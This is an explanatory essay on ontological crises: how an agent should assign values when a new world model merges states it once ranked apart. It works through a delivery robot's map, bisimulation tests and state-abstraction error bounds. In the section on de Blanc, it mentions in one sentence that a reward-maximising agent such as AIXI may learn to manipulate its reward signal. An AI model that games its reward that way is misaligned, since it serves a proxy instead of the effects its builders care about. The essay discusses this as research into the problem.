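# How to value a state when a new world model merges old states that were ranked apart

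## The problem: two differently valued states turn out to be one

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, where an agent is any person or thing that acts to bring about a goal. To act well, an agent needs a *world model*, or *ontology*, which is the set of states it thinks the world can be in, along with its beliefs about how they change. It also needs a view about which states are better. This is usually a *utility function*, which gives each state a number, higher for better states.

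An agent may learn that its world model listed the wrong states, and values defined over those states may then fit the world badly or not at all. An agent is in an *ontological crisis* when its values still refer to a world model it has given up.

Sometimes a new world model merges two old states that the agent had ranked one above the other. The agent then has two old values for a single state. Someone who admires one novelist, can't stand another, and then finds out that both names belong to the same writer is in roughly this position.

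### A robot with a wrong map

A delivery robot has a map of a building with five places on it. Its utility function U gives each place a value, which is how good it is, for the robot's purposes, to be there:

| Place | A | C | E | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 6 | 5.2 | 5 | 0 |

Then the robot finds that A and B are one room with two doors, and that C and D are another. E is unchanged. What are rooms AB and CD now worth?

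The *merge map* f sends each old state to the new state it turned out to be, so f(A) = f(B) = AB, f(C) = f(D) = CD, and f(E) = E. All the old states that f sends to the same new state form a *merged group*. The merged groups are {A, B} for AB, {C, D} for CD, and {E} for E. The robot needs a new utility function U' over the three new states.

Ideally, every old state s would keep its value in the new model, so that U'(f(s)) = U(s). This works for E, which gets U'(E) = 5.2, but U'(AB) would have to equal both 10 and 0. The merge also affects comparisons with states that did not merge. On the old map, E ranked below A and above B. Whether AB ranks above E, below it or level with it, at least one of those comparisons is lost.

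The next time the robot has to choose between going to AB and going to E, it needs to know which is better. So it needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns the old values in a merged group into one value for the new state.

### What the numbers mean

Which rules make sense depends on what the 10, the 6 and the rest stand for, so the standard terms need some care.

An agent has a *strict preference* for one state over another when it ranks that state higher, and it is *indifferent* between two states when it ranks them equally. On the usual account, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), strict preference by definition runs one way only, so if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. It follows that nothing is strictly better than itself. The robot's old preference now conflicts with this rule. Its old map treated A and B as separate states,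 so it could rank A above B, but the new map calls both of them AB, which turns "A is better than B" into "AB is better than AB".

Utilities are *ordinal* if they carry only the order of the states, so 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for A, C, E, D, B would work as well as the robot's own numbers. *Cardinal* utilities also carry the relative size of the gaps. A is valued 4 above C, and C is valued 0.8 above E, so the first gap is five times the second. As with degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero point is a convention. B is the lowest of the five states, but its value of 0 doesn't mean it is worthless, and adding 100 to every value would change nothing.

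The standard way to give the gaps between utilities meaning is to use gambles. A *credence* is the probability an agent assigns to something, and the *expected utility* of an uncertain prospect is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences in them. Suppose the building has an unreliable lift that lets the robot out at A with probability 0.6 and at B otherwise. The ride has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is the value of C, so a robot with these utilities is indifferent between taking the lift and going straight to C.

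Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, reasoned in the other direction, constructing the numbers from an agent's preferences between gambles. On this approach, the delivery robot's value of 5.2 for E means that E is exactly as good as a lift ride with a 0.52 chance of A and a 0.48 chance of B. Similarly, D is as good as a ride with even odds of A or B.

The merge upsets these comparisons along with the plain ones. Once A and B, the two ends of the robot's measuring scale, are one room, every version of the lift ride ends in that room, whatever the odds. Taken literally, the old preferences now make AB exactly as good as C, E and D, although the robot ranked those three places apart.

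### Where the question comes from

Peter de Blanc (2011) first stated the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Programmers write an artificial agent's utility function over a world model they understand, and the agent later replaces that model with a better one. In one example, an agent schooled in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may contain no reference to atoms, which would leave the old goal undefined. De Blanc asks how to systematically translate a utility function on the old states into one on the new states.

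One way to avoid the question is to define utility on what the agent senses, because the set of possible sensations stays the same when the world model changes. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the values it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the outside world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

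The two doors of room AB may well look different through the robot's camera. If the robot valued camera images, it could keep preferring the view of one door to the view of the other without conflict. But it would then be ranking views of doors, which is presumably not what anyone wants a delivery robot to do.

Wei Dai extended the question to people in a December 2012 post, which is in the reading list of the *Ontological Crisis* page on the web forum LessWrong. People value things such as selves and pains, which belong to an everyday picture of the world and have no obvious place in a description of it in terms of particles. The LessWrong page gives a more familiar example, a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that came from their old view of life.

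The pseudonymous writer niplav explicitly mentions merging in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a set of notes begun in March 2022. The notes treat preferences as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow from each state to any state it is preferred to. In a couple of sentences on ontological crises, niplav remarks that a node may split into two or more, or two or more nodes may merge, and that a general procedure for making preferences consistent could then repair the result.

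*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (niplav, October 2024) later treated the problem at greater length. It allows an old option to turn out to be several new options, each to some degree, so one framework covers both splits and merges. In its example, an agent prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals, then adopts a better list of categories: mammals, insects, birds and fish. Land animals turn out to be half mammals and half insects, so that category splits. Mammals include animals from all three old categories, so in that respect the old categories merge.

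The same essay distinguishes an ontological *shift*, in which the world model changes while the goals stay the same, from the *crisis* that results. People often confuse the two. The essay also calls the problem of ontological crises under-researched. A year later, Abram Demski's *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) still treated it as unsolved.

### Merging and splitting

The problem has had little attention, and most of that has gone to splitting, where one old state turns out to be several new ones. De Blanc's worked example is mainly of this kind. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's method, which matches up the two models by how they behave, gives the right-hand square of the new corridor a value of 1 and every other square 0, as one would hope.

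The middle square of the new corridor corresponds about half to one old square and half to another, so even this example involves a little merging. But both old squares had the value 0, so their values did not conflict.

The vocabulary also fits splitting or adding states better than merging them. One of the terms that niplav (2024) lists for the problem is "model splintering", which suggests a concept breaking into pieces. Philosophers who study how a rational agent should respond to new possibilities usually work with two cases. In *refinement*, an old possibility divides into finer ones, and in *expansion*, the agent thinks of a possibility that was missing from the list. Both make the list of possibilities longer, while a merge makes it shorter.

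Splitting a state might be easier than merging two. Suppose the robot learns that E is really two rooms, E1 and E2. Each room came only from E, so each can inherit E's value, 5.2. This preserves every old comparison, so A is still better than both rooms and both are still better than D. But inheritance also makes E1 and E2 equal by default. The robot may have good reason to value them differently, and its old values give no guidance about that.

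After a merge, the robot has conflicting guidance. The map from new states back to old ones is no longer an ordinary function, because AB came from two old states, so the rule "give it the value of the state it came from" gives two different values.

So an agent has to draw new distinctions when a state splits and give some up when states merge. An update can require both, as with the land animals, but the robot's update only merges states, and the robot is certain about the merge. A more realistic agent would spread its credence over many possible maps. De Blanc makes the same simplification, using one old model and one new one.

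### The candidate rules

Several ways of choosing U'(AB) and U'(CD) suggest themselves:

- Equal averaging: add up the old values in the merged group and divide by how many there are.
- Weighting by prior credence: take an average in which each old value counts in proportion to the credence the agent gave that old state before the update. If the robot had thought itself three times as likely to be at A as at B, AB gets 7.5.
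- Best case: take the highest old value in the group (the maximum).
- Worst case: take the lowest (the minimum).
- Discarding the preference: treat the old ranking of A over B as a mistake with no bearing on the new room, and find a value for AB from some other source.
- Rebuilding from pairwise comparisons: restate each old comparison, such as "A above C" or "E above D", in terms of the new states, and look for the ranking that conflicts with them least.

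Taking the best or worst case requires only ordinal utilities, because the ranking is enough to identify the highest or lowest member of a group. Both kinds of averaging depend on the size of the differences between utilities, so they require cardinal utilities.

Three of the rules give definite answers from the five old values alone:

| Rule | AB | CD | E | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
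| Equal average | 5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | CD, E, AB |
| Maximum | 10 | 6 | 5.2 | AB, CD, E |
| Minimum | 0 | 5 | 5.2 | E, CD, AB |

The other three can produce an order only if they are also given the robot's credences, a new source of value for the merged rooms, or a way to count conflicts between comparisons.

The robot's old values and its discovery about the doors were the same in every row, but each of the three new states has the highest value under one of the rules. A robot ordered to go to the best place in the building would head for CD if it averaged, AB if it took the maximum, and E if it took the minimum.

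## Checking that the states really merge

The rules disagree so badly that the robot should first make sure it needs one. Its new map has a single entry for A and B, and there are three ways that could have come about:

- The distinction never existed. A and B are one room, which the robot had counted twice.
- The new map is only coarser. A and B are separate places, and the map lumps them together.
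- The distinction is real but belongs elsewhere. There is one room, but the old preference was really about something else, such as how the robot gets there.

An agent needs an aggregation rule only if the distinction between the old states never existed. If the new map is too coarse, the agent can go back to a finer one. If the distinction belongs elsewhere, the agent can add the missing information to its new states.

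### Do the two states behave alike?

Computer scientists have a formal test for whether a model can treat two states as one. They often apply it to a *Markov decision process*, a model that moves in steps, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Write P(t | s, a) for the probability of ending up in state t after taking action a in state s. For a merged group G, P(G | s, a) is the probability of ending up anywhere in G, which is the sum of P(t | s, a) over all the states t in G. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group if

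- the agent observes the same thing in both, and
- P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every action a and every merged group G.

A grouping that meets both conditions is a *bisimulation*. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) expresses the second condition using the merge map f. Moving in the old model and then applying f must give the same probabilities as applying f and then moving in the new model.

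Suppose the robot has one action, crossing the hall, which sometimes goes wrong and leaves it at E:

| Start | Result on the old map | Result on the new map |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 0.9, E 0.1 | CD 0.9, E 0.1 |
| B | D 0.9, E 0.1 | CD 0.9, E 0.1 |
| C | A 1 | AB 1 |
| D | B 1 | AB 1 |

Crossing from A and crossing from B lead to different old states, but to the same new states with the same probabilities. So A and B pass the second condition, and so do C and D. The two merges depend on each other. If C and D were separate rooms, it would matter which door of AB the robot was standing at, and A and B would fail the condition.

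Whether A and B meet the first condition depends on what the robot counts as an observation. If it counts raw camera images, a difference in door colour is enough to keep A and B permanently separate. It would do better to compare what is inside, such as the shelves and the floor plan.

The robot can't look up the true probabilities, but it can repeat the same series of actions many times from each door and compare what it observes. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) study a criterion of this kind, *trace equivalence*, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They show that its relationship to bisimulation depends on how much of the state the agent can observe.

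An older condition, *lumpability*, covers processes in which no agent chooses actions. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (Romanello, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) defines it for processes in continuous time. All the states in a group must have the same total rate of moving to each of the other groups. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved that the merged process stays memoryless wherever it starts, meaning its future depends only on its present state, if and only if this condition holds.

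The condition on transitions is easy to satisfy on its own. Romanello and colleagues point out that it always holds if you put every state into one group, because the process can then never leave the group. A robot that merged all five places into "the building" would correctly predict that it was going to be in the building, but the prediction would be useless. The requirement that merged states also look the same prevents this.

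Even the full test shows only that two states behave alike, so two identical storerooms at opposite ends of the building might pass it. To check whether A and B are the same room, the robot can leave a parcel at A, drive round to B and look for it. In effect, this repeats the test on a richer model, where the state includes the positions of parcels. If the parcel is there, A and B are almost certainly one room, and nothing in the building corresponds to the old distinction between them.

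### A map that is too coarse

Now suppose the robot's owner gives it a smaller map to save memory, and the robot has learned nothing new about the doors. The map has one entry for each wing of the building, and A and B are both in the east wing. A has a charging point and B doesn't, so the robot values A at 10 and B at 0.

On the new map, trying to charge in the east wing sometimes works and sometimes fails. The robot could predict which if it remembered its route, because some routes end at A and others at B. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, where a model merges two states that lead to different places. What happens next in the merged model depends on the agent's earlier actions, so no Markov decision process over the merged states can be faithful to the original. If an agent finds that what happens after a merged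 state depends on how it got there, it has probably merged too much.

The solution is to put A and B back on the map with their old values, which keeps every old preference. If the robot doesn't have space for that, it can navigate by the small map and keep a separate list of values for exact places. It might still have to give the whole east wing one value, which would be a forecast of how good a spot it will end up in. It could improve that forecast by finding out more about where it was heading, whereas if two doors lead to the same room, there is nothing more to find out.

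A coarse map can also pass the test. Suppose the two identical storerooms belong to different firms. A map made for navigation can safely merge them, but a robot that delivers to only one of the firms needs to know which is which. The rooms differ only in their relation to something else, in this case their owners. The robot can keep a single description of the storeroom and attach the owner's name to it, giving the states (storeroom, firm 1) and (storeroom, firm 2).

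### A distinction that belongs to the history

An agent can enlarge its states in the same way to record how they came about, but it is much less clear whether the agent should do so in the case of personal identity.

Ines cares about surviving. She would hate for a machine to destroy her in her sleep and leave an exact copy in her bed, even if nobody, including the copy, ever found out. She believes she has a soul that the copy would lack. She assigns a value of 10 to S, the state in which she wakes up tomorrow, and 0 to R, the state in which the copy wakes up.

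Then Ines stops believing in souls. She now thinks that a person is a body with its memories and mental life, all of which the copy would share. If the machine leaves no other trace, S and R are the same state, W, in which someone with Ines's body and memories wakes up in her bed. So f(S) = f(R) = W, and she has two values for W. Philosophers have argued for decades about cases like this, the best known of which is Derek Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a traveller and builds a copy somewhere else.

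Ines can restore the distinction by valuing *histories*, which are sequences of states, instead of states at a single moment:

- h₁: Ines goes to bed, she sleeps through the night, W.
- h₂: Ines goes to bed, the machine destroys her and builds the copy, W.

She can now set U'(h₁) = 10 and U'(h₂) = 0 without ranking anything above itself, because the two histories differ in the middle even though both end in W.

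There are usually far too many histories to value one by one. Five states and ten steps already allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. But Ines only needs to add one fact to the end state, which gives her (W, slept) and (W, copied).

Treating histories as states is a standard technique in *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its *reward*, a numerical score. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), for example, the agent can't see the true state of its environment, so it uses its record of past observations and actions as the state. Such a record wouldn't help Ines, because she and the copy would both remember going to bed and waking up. Her histories have to include what happened while she was asleep.

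An obvious objection is that Ines is still relying on the concept of a soul. She says she has given up souls, yet she sorts histories into the same two classes as before and gives them the same numbers. Without souls, the difference between h₁ and h₂ is that some matter was rearranged overnight. It doesn't bother her that her body replaces much of its matter anyway, or that a general anaesthetic would interrupt her consciousness. Why, then, should this interruption lower a history's value by 10 points?

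Ines can reply that h₁ and h₂ still differ on her new view, even without souls, because one unbroken bodily process runs all the way through h₁ but stops partway through h₂. People often care where a thing came from without believing it has a hidden essence. For example, many would refuse to swap their wedding ring for a perfect duplicate.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it shows only that Ines *could* value bodily continuity, not that she ever did. One way to find out is to consider a case that separates the soul from the body, and ask whether, when she still believed in souls, she would have minded the machine if her soul had moved into the copy.

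If she wouldn't have minded, she cared only about the soul, and ranking h₁ above h₂ is a new preference made to resemble the old one. Suppose instead that she would have valued that outcome at 7. If her two concerns add up, bodily continuity accounts for 3 of the 10 points between S and R, and she can keep those 3 by valuing histories. She still needs a rule for the other 7, which depended on a soul that, on her new view, never existed.

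The delivery robot could do the same thing with its doors, valuing "AB, entered by door A" at 10 and "AB, entered by door B" at 0. Any agent can preserve any distinction this way, so being able to do it is not a reason to do it. The robot's values were for being in places, whichever door it used. If it attached them to the doors, it might drive all the way around the building to enter the same room from the other side.

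### Same behaviour, different values

Ines's enlarged states (W, slept) and (W, copied) lead to the same future with the same probabilities whatever anyone does, and nobody can tell them apart. A model built only for prediction should merge them, and it should merge the robot's A and B for the same reason. The problem is hard because the states in each pair have the same dynamics but different values.

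Reinforcement learning has a large literature on *state abstraction*, which means grouping states so that an agent has fewer to deal with. But the standard definitions often rule out merging states that were ranked apart, because they allow states to share a group only if they have equal rewards. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, build this requirement into their definition of bisimulation, and so does *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026).

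An example from Ferns and colleagues shows how much the requirement matters. Their model has four states, s, t, u and v, and a single action. If no state gives a reward, all four merge into one. If v gives any positive reward, it must stay separate, and s and t can merge only if they have the same chance of leading to v. The transitions are the same in both cases, so the difference in which states can merge comes only from the reward.

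Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same result with an algorithm. It first groups states with equal rewards. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group, and repeats this until no more splits are possible. It never joins groups, so if the robot used its values as rewards, its five places would start in five separate groups and stay there, and the robot would keep its wrong map.

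The requirement makes sense for these researchers because they start with a correct model that is too big and want a smaller one that leads to the same decisions. Dean and Givan prove that an exact solution of their reduced model gives an exact solution of the original. The researchers can keep two states separate if merging them would do harm, but the robot can't, because its old model was wrong and there is only one room.

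Relaxing the requirement doesn't help much. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and allows those within a group to differ by a small tolerance. If the robot divides its values by 10, C is at 0.6 and D at 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.1 would let them merge. But A is at 1 and B at 0, the largest possible difference.

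Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, define the reward of a merged state as a weighted average of its members' rewards. They assume that all the members have the same reward, so the weights make no difference and the definition doesn't show how to combine rewards that differ.

We can leave values out of the test altogether. Zhang and colleagues require merged states to have equal rewards only when the reward is what the agent observes, and *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) similarly treats rewards as one more observable that has to match. Requiring equal rewards is reasonable for an agent that receives its reward from the environment. If one place gives a reward of 10 and another gives 0, the agent can tell them apart, so they are not the same place. But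 the delivery robot assigned its values to entries on a map rather than reading them off the rooms. The map was wrong, so the gap between 10 and 0 is not evidence that there are two rooms.

De Blanc's method matches an old model to a new one without considering values. It compares how the two models respond to each action and which sensor readings they predict, and it translates the utilities only after finding the best match. The matching step can therefore pair one new state with two old states of very different value.

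## What any rule must lose

Suppose the parcel test confirms both of the robot's merges, so it needs an aggregation rule. Any rule will lose some of the robot's old preferences, but the robot can work out which ones, and how much it loses, before it picks a rule.

### No rule keeps the old preference

Let a and b be old states with U(a) > U(b), and suppose f(a) = f(b). A utility function gives each new state exactly one value, so U'(f(a)) = U'(f(b)). Keeping the preference would require U'(f(a)) > U'(f(b)), which contradicts this equality.

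Whether the robot averages, takes the maximum, asks its owner, or rolls a die, U' gives AB a single number. De Blanc's translation method does too. It matches each new state to a probability distribution over old states and takes the expected old utility. If AB corresponds to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, AB gets 10p.

In the corridor example, de Blanc noticed that an agent could translate an old state into the new model and back, and recover the same square with probability at least 0.85. If the new model merges A and B into a single state AB, the agent can't recover both this reliably. AB translates back to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, whichever state the agent started from. The chances of recovering A and of recovering B therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most 0.5.

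A richer scale of value than single numbers cannot preserve the old preference between A and B. The robot could score each place on several counts, such as shelter and access to power, and give it a vector (a list of numbers). It could rank the vectors *lexically*, the way a dictionary orders words, comparing the second numbers only when the first numbers tie. It could even store the whole set {10, 0} as the value of AB. But whatever kind of object v it assigns to AB, v is the value of both f(A) and f(B). Keeping the preference would therefore mean ranking v above itself, which strict preference rules out on any scale. A richer scale can still keep a record of the old values, which a rule might use.

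### When nothing is lost

U' can keep every strict preference if and only if U is constant on each merged group.

If U isn't constant on some group, the group contains two old states that the robot ranked apart, and it loses that preference by the argument above. If U is constant on every group, let U'(t) be the old value that all the members of t's group share. Then U'(f(s)) = U(s) for every old state s, so every comparison survives, along with the size of every gap. (A new state that no old state turned out to be can take any value.)

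In this case the averages, the maximum and the minimum all agree, because the merged states all have the same U. The equal-reward requirement in state abstraction is the same condition applied to rewards instead of U.

### Forbidding reversals

The robot had ten strict preferences on its old map. It must lose two of them, A over B and C over D, because each pair now shares a room. The other eight, such as A over C and E over B, are between places that are still in different rooms. It seems reasonable to require at least that none of these eight reverse, though they may become ties: if U(a) > U(b), then U'(f(a)) ≥ U'(f(b)).

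This is a stronger demand than it looks. Take two new states X and Y. Suppose X contains an old state that was better than some old state in Y, and Y contains an old state that was better than some old state in X. Then U'(X) ≥ U'(Y) and U'(Y) ≥ U'(X), so X and Y have to be equal. Every pair of new states on the robot's map is in this position:

| Pair | One old preference | An opposing one |
|---|---|---|
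| AB and CD | A over C (10 > 6) | D over B (5 > 0) |
| AB and E | A over E (10 > 5.2) | E over B (5.2 > 0) |
| CD and E | C over E (6 > 5.2) | E over D (5.2 > 5) |

So a robot that never reverses an old ranking must be indifferent among all three. If the building has a sixth place, F, worth 12 and not part of any merge, F can still rank first without a tie, because no old state ranked above it.

A quick way to find the ties is to compare the merged groups' ranges, each running from the group's worst old value to its best. Two groups must tie if their ranges overlap, meaning the best value in each is higher than the worst in the other.

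Ties also spread, because two things that are equal to a third are equal to each other. Suppose the old map of another building listed each of three rooms twice, with these values:

- North room: 0 and 4
- Middle room: 3 and 7
- South room: 6 and 10

Both entries for the south room rank above both entries for the north room, so the old preferences between those two rooms all agree. But the middle room overlaps with both and has to tie with both, so the south and north rooms have to tie with each other.

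A single merge can erase many preferences this way. Suppose a map has 100 places with 100 different values, and the best and worst turn out to be the same place. The other 98 fall between them, so they all have to tie with the merged place, and therefore with each other. The robot loses all 98 × 97 / 2 = 4,753 strict preferences among those 98 places, even though none of them had anything to do with the mistake on the map.

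Only a ranking of blocks survives. Two new states belong to the same block if a chain of overlapping ranges connects them. All states in a block tie, but the blocks can keep their old order, because ranges in different blocks don't overlap and so one block lies entirely above the other. The robot has two blocks, one containing F and a lower one containing AB, CD and E.

The robot could avoid the spread of ties by leaving some pairs unranked, for example by ranking X above Y only if every old state in X was better than every old state in Y. Unlike two states tied with a third, two states unranked against a third can still be ranked against each other, so the 98 places would keep their order and the south room would stay above the north room. But the robot wouldn't rank AB against E, and it needed new values to choose between them. Economists have proved related limits on ranking whole sets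 of options.

Forbidding all reversals is therefore too demanding in most cases. Any rule that puts AB, CD and E in a strict order must reverse at least one old preference. Equal averaging, for example, puts CD above AB, although the robot used to prefer A to both C and D. If some reversals are inevitable, it makes sense to consider their size. C was only 0.8 better than E, while A was 4.8 better, so reversing the preference for C over E seems less serious than reversing the preference for A over E.

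### How far a value has to move

Let M be the best old value in a merged group and m the worst, and suppose the robot gives the new state the value v. The distance from v to M and the distance from v to m add up to at least M − m, so they can't both be less than half of it. Whatever v is, it misses some old value in the group by at least the *half-gap*

h = (M − m) / 2.

The half-gap is 5 for AB, 0.5 for CD and 0 for E. It depends on the sizes of differences, so it has no meaning for ordinal utilities. It carries over to vectors, since the argument uses only the triangle inequality.

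Only the midpoint between M and m limits the largest miss to h. Equal averaging gives the midpoint for AB and CD only because each group has two members. If a group had the values 10, 9 and 2, the average would be 7, which misses the 2 by 5. The midpoint would be 6, with a largest miss of 4. With the maximum or the minimum, the largest miss is always the full gap, which is 10 for AB.

The meaning of these misses depends on whether A and B are really one room. If they are, the room was never worth 10 or 0, so a miss of 5 is only the distance between the robot's new values and its old ones, not an error about the world. If the map is merely too coarse, A and B are two real places, and the robot can end up in the worse one, so the gap can leave it worse off.

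### From gaps in value to lost performance

Research on state abstraction deals with the coarse map. The agent collects a reward at every step and *discounts* later rewards, multiplying a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ = 0.9. The *optimal value* V*(s) is the discounted total an agent starting at s can expect if it acts as well as possible.

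Small gaps in reward can become large gaps in V*. Take the robot that crosses the hall, treat its old map as correct, and let the reward at each place be its old value divided by 10. A and B differ by 1 in reward, and C and D differ by 0.1. But A usually leads to C, which leads back to A, while B usually leads to D, which leads back to B. Let y be the gap in V* between A and B, and x the gap between C and D. With γ = 0.9 and a 0.9 chance of a successful crossing from A or B,

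y = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9x and x = 0.1 + 0.9y.

The solution is y ≈ 3.99 and x ≈ 3.69, so the gap between C and D is almost 37 times the gap in their rewards.

Let ε be the largest gap in V* within any merged group, and suppose the agent plans with one value per group, found by averaging over the members. In *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Li and Bertsekas (2025) prove that this value differs from each member's V* by at most ε/(1 − γ). They credit the original 1996 result to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, and extend it to cases where an old state belongs partly to several new ones, as the land animals did.

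The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because each value is computed from other values that already contain errors. If e is the largest error, averaging within a group contributes at most ε to it, and using merged values to plan the next step contributes at most γe. So e ≤ ε + γe, which rearranges to e ≤ ε/(1 − γ). Each merged state's value must be an average over its own members. Li and Bertsekas give an example where two merged states take their values from each other's members, and the results are wrong even though ε is 0.

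Wrong values do harm only if they lead to wrong choices. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, put a limit on that harm. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and write Q*(s, a) for the total an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Two states may merge only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. The merged state's rewards and transition probabilities can be any weighted average of its members'. If the agent finds the best policy for the merged model and follows it in the original, then from any starting state it loses at most

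2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with acting optimally. The proof first shows that Q* values in the merged model are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. The agent may overrate one action by that much and underrate another by the same amount, so a single choice can cost it 2ε/(1 − γ). It may make a choice like that at every step, which brings in 1/(1 − γ) a second time.

This bound is often too loose to be useful. An agent can never lose more than 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total, so the bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.95, the value Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, ε has to be below 0.025, when totals can be as high as 20. For the robot in the hall, the formula allows a loss of about 798, although the largest possible loss is 10. The robot's actual loss is 0 because it has only one action.

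In the experiments, merging states did not reduce performance in a ten-state chain and reduced it very little in a grid with mines. In a taxi task, performance was unaffected until ε reached about 0.025, then dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the merged model losing information that the taxi needed to complete its task.

The 2016 paper also gave bounds for three other ways of deciding which states to merge. The proof of one bound, for merging states with similar rewards and transitions, contained a mistake. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Ali Taïga and colleagues caught the mistake and improved the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). They also prove that, however small a difference this criterion permits between merged states, there is some problem in which the merged model's best policy falls short of the optimum.

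*Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) gives an example of how a small gap in value between merged states can cause a large loss. In a simplified version, an agent in a waiting room can walk home and stay there for free, or pay to remain in the waiting room. There are also many toll booths, which charge 2 once and lead home, and many prize booths, which pay out 2 once and lead to the waiting room. The agent's model merges home with the toll booths and the waiting room with the prize booths. Within each group, the optimal totals differ by only 2.

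Suppose the agent gives every member of a group equal weight. Nearly all the members of the home group are toll booths, and they all lead back into the home group, so going home looks like paying a toll of 2 at every step forever, which adds up to 20 when γ = 0.9. By the same reasoning, the waiting room appears to pay out 20. The difference is 40, or 36 after one step's discount, so the agent will pay almost 36 at every step to avoid going home, even though going home is free. Its total loss is close to 360. Van Roy proves that the loss can get arbitrarily close to 4γh/(1 − γ)², where h is now the largest half-gap in V*, and that it can't exceed this for any fixed set of weights. In the example h is 1, so the formula gives 360.

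The choice of weights made this much worse. If the agent weights each state in a group by how often it visits that state, the booths hardly count, because it spends nearly all its time at home or in the waiting room. It then values both groups at about 0 and walks home. Van Roy shows that with such weights, the loss averaged over the states the agent visits is at most 2γh/(1 − γ), or 18 in the example. But such weights don't always exist, and Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find them.

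### The cost of acting alike

A coarse map can also cause losses when the old values don't conflict. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, separate the two sources of error. They show that the merged values miss the true V* by at most

(2h + δ) / (1 − γ),

where h is again the largest half-gap in V*, and δ is the cost of making all the members of a group act alike. To find δ, give the groups the values that fit V* best and plan one step ahead. Then compare two averages over each group. In one, each member takes its own best action, and in the other, a single action has to serve them all. The largest difference is δ. If δ is 0, the bound becomes 2h/(1 − γ), which is the result of Li and Bertsekas, who let each old state choose its own action.

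Suppose two corridor ends look alike, but one has a charger on the left and the other has it on the right. The two ends are equally good, so merging them leaves h at 0. But a robot that has to do the same thing at both ends will miss the charger at one. If finding the charger is worth 1 and the two ends have equal weight, δ is 0.5. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where a merge forces an agent to choose its direction at random, so it may get stuck.

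A gap in V* can't reveal this kind of loss, so the algorithm compares estimated Q-values to decide which groups to split. It also applies a penalty for each merged state. In a maze of 256 squares, a high penalty produced 34 merged states, and the agent ignored two narrow shortcuts. Halving the penalty produced 55 merged states, and the agent used the shortcuts.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) allows each old state to have its own labels for the actions. "Towards the charger" can then mean left at one end of the corridor and right at the other, and the merge does no harm. The paper also covers agents that don't discount, for which 1/(1 − γ) would be infinite. If V* and the values of matching actions differ by at most ε within each group, an agent that aims to maximize its average reward per step loses at most 16Kε per step,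 where K is the number of rounds of planning in the merged model that will halve any disagreement about relative values. The result applies only if such a K exists.

The delivery robot really has found one room with two doors, so it loses nothing by acting the same way at A and B. The only loss left is that AB's value can't match both old values, which were assigned to two separate places that never existed. The midpoint, 5, keeps AB as close as possible to both old values, but that matters only if the robot has some reason to stay close to them.

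## Averaging the old values with equal or structural weights

The simplest way for the robot to make AB's value reflect both old values is to average them equally. This ranks CD first at 5.5, E second at 5.2 and AB last at 5.

### The case for equal weights

Equal averaging needs only the old values. The robot doesn't have to remember how likely it thought it was to be at A, or decide which of two mistaken entries should count for more. For a group of any size, the average is also the value closest to the old ones, in the sense that it has the smallest sum of squared differences from them. For example, if AB gets 5 + d, it differs from 10 by 5 − d and from 0 by 5 + d. The squares of these differences add up to 50 + 2d², which is smallest when d = 0.

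The rule has a long history in the study of *decisions under ignorance*, where an agent has to choose without probabilities for the possible states of the world. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, lists it as the Laplace criterion, which ranks options by their average utility, as if every state were equally likely. Sinn (1980) defends it, arguing that an agent in complete ignorance is wise to give each of n states a probability of 1/n.

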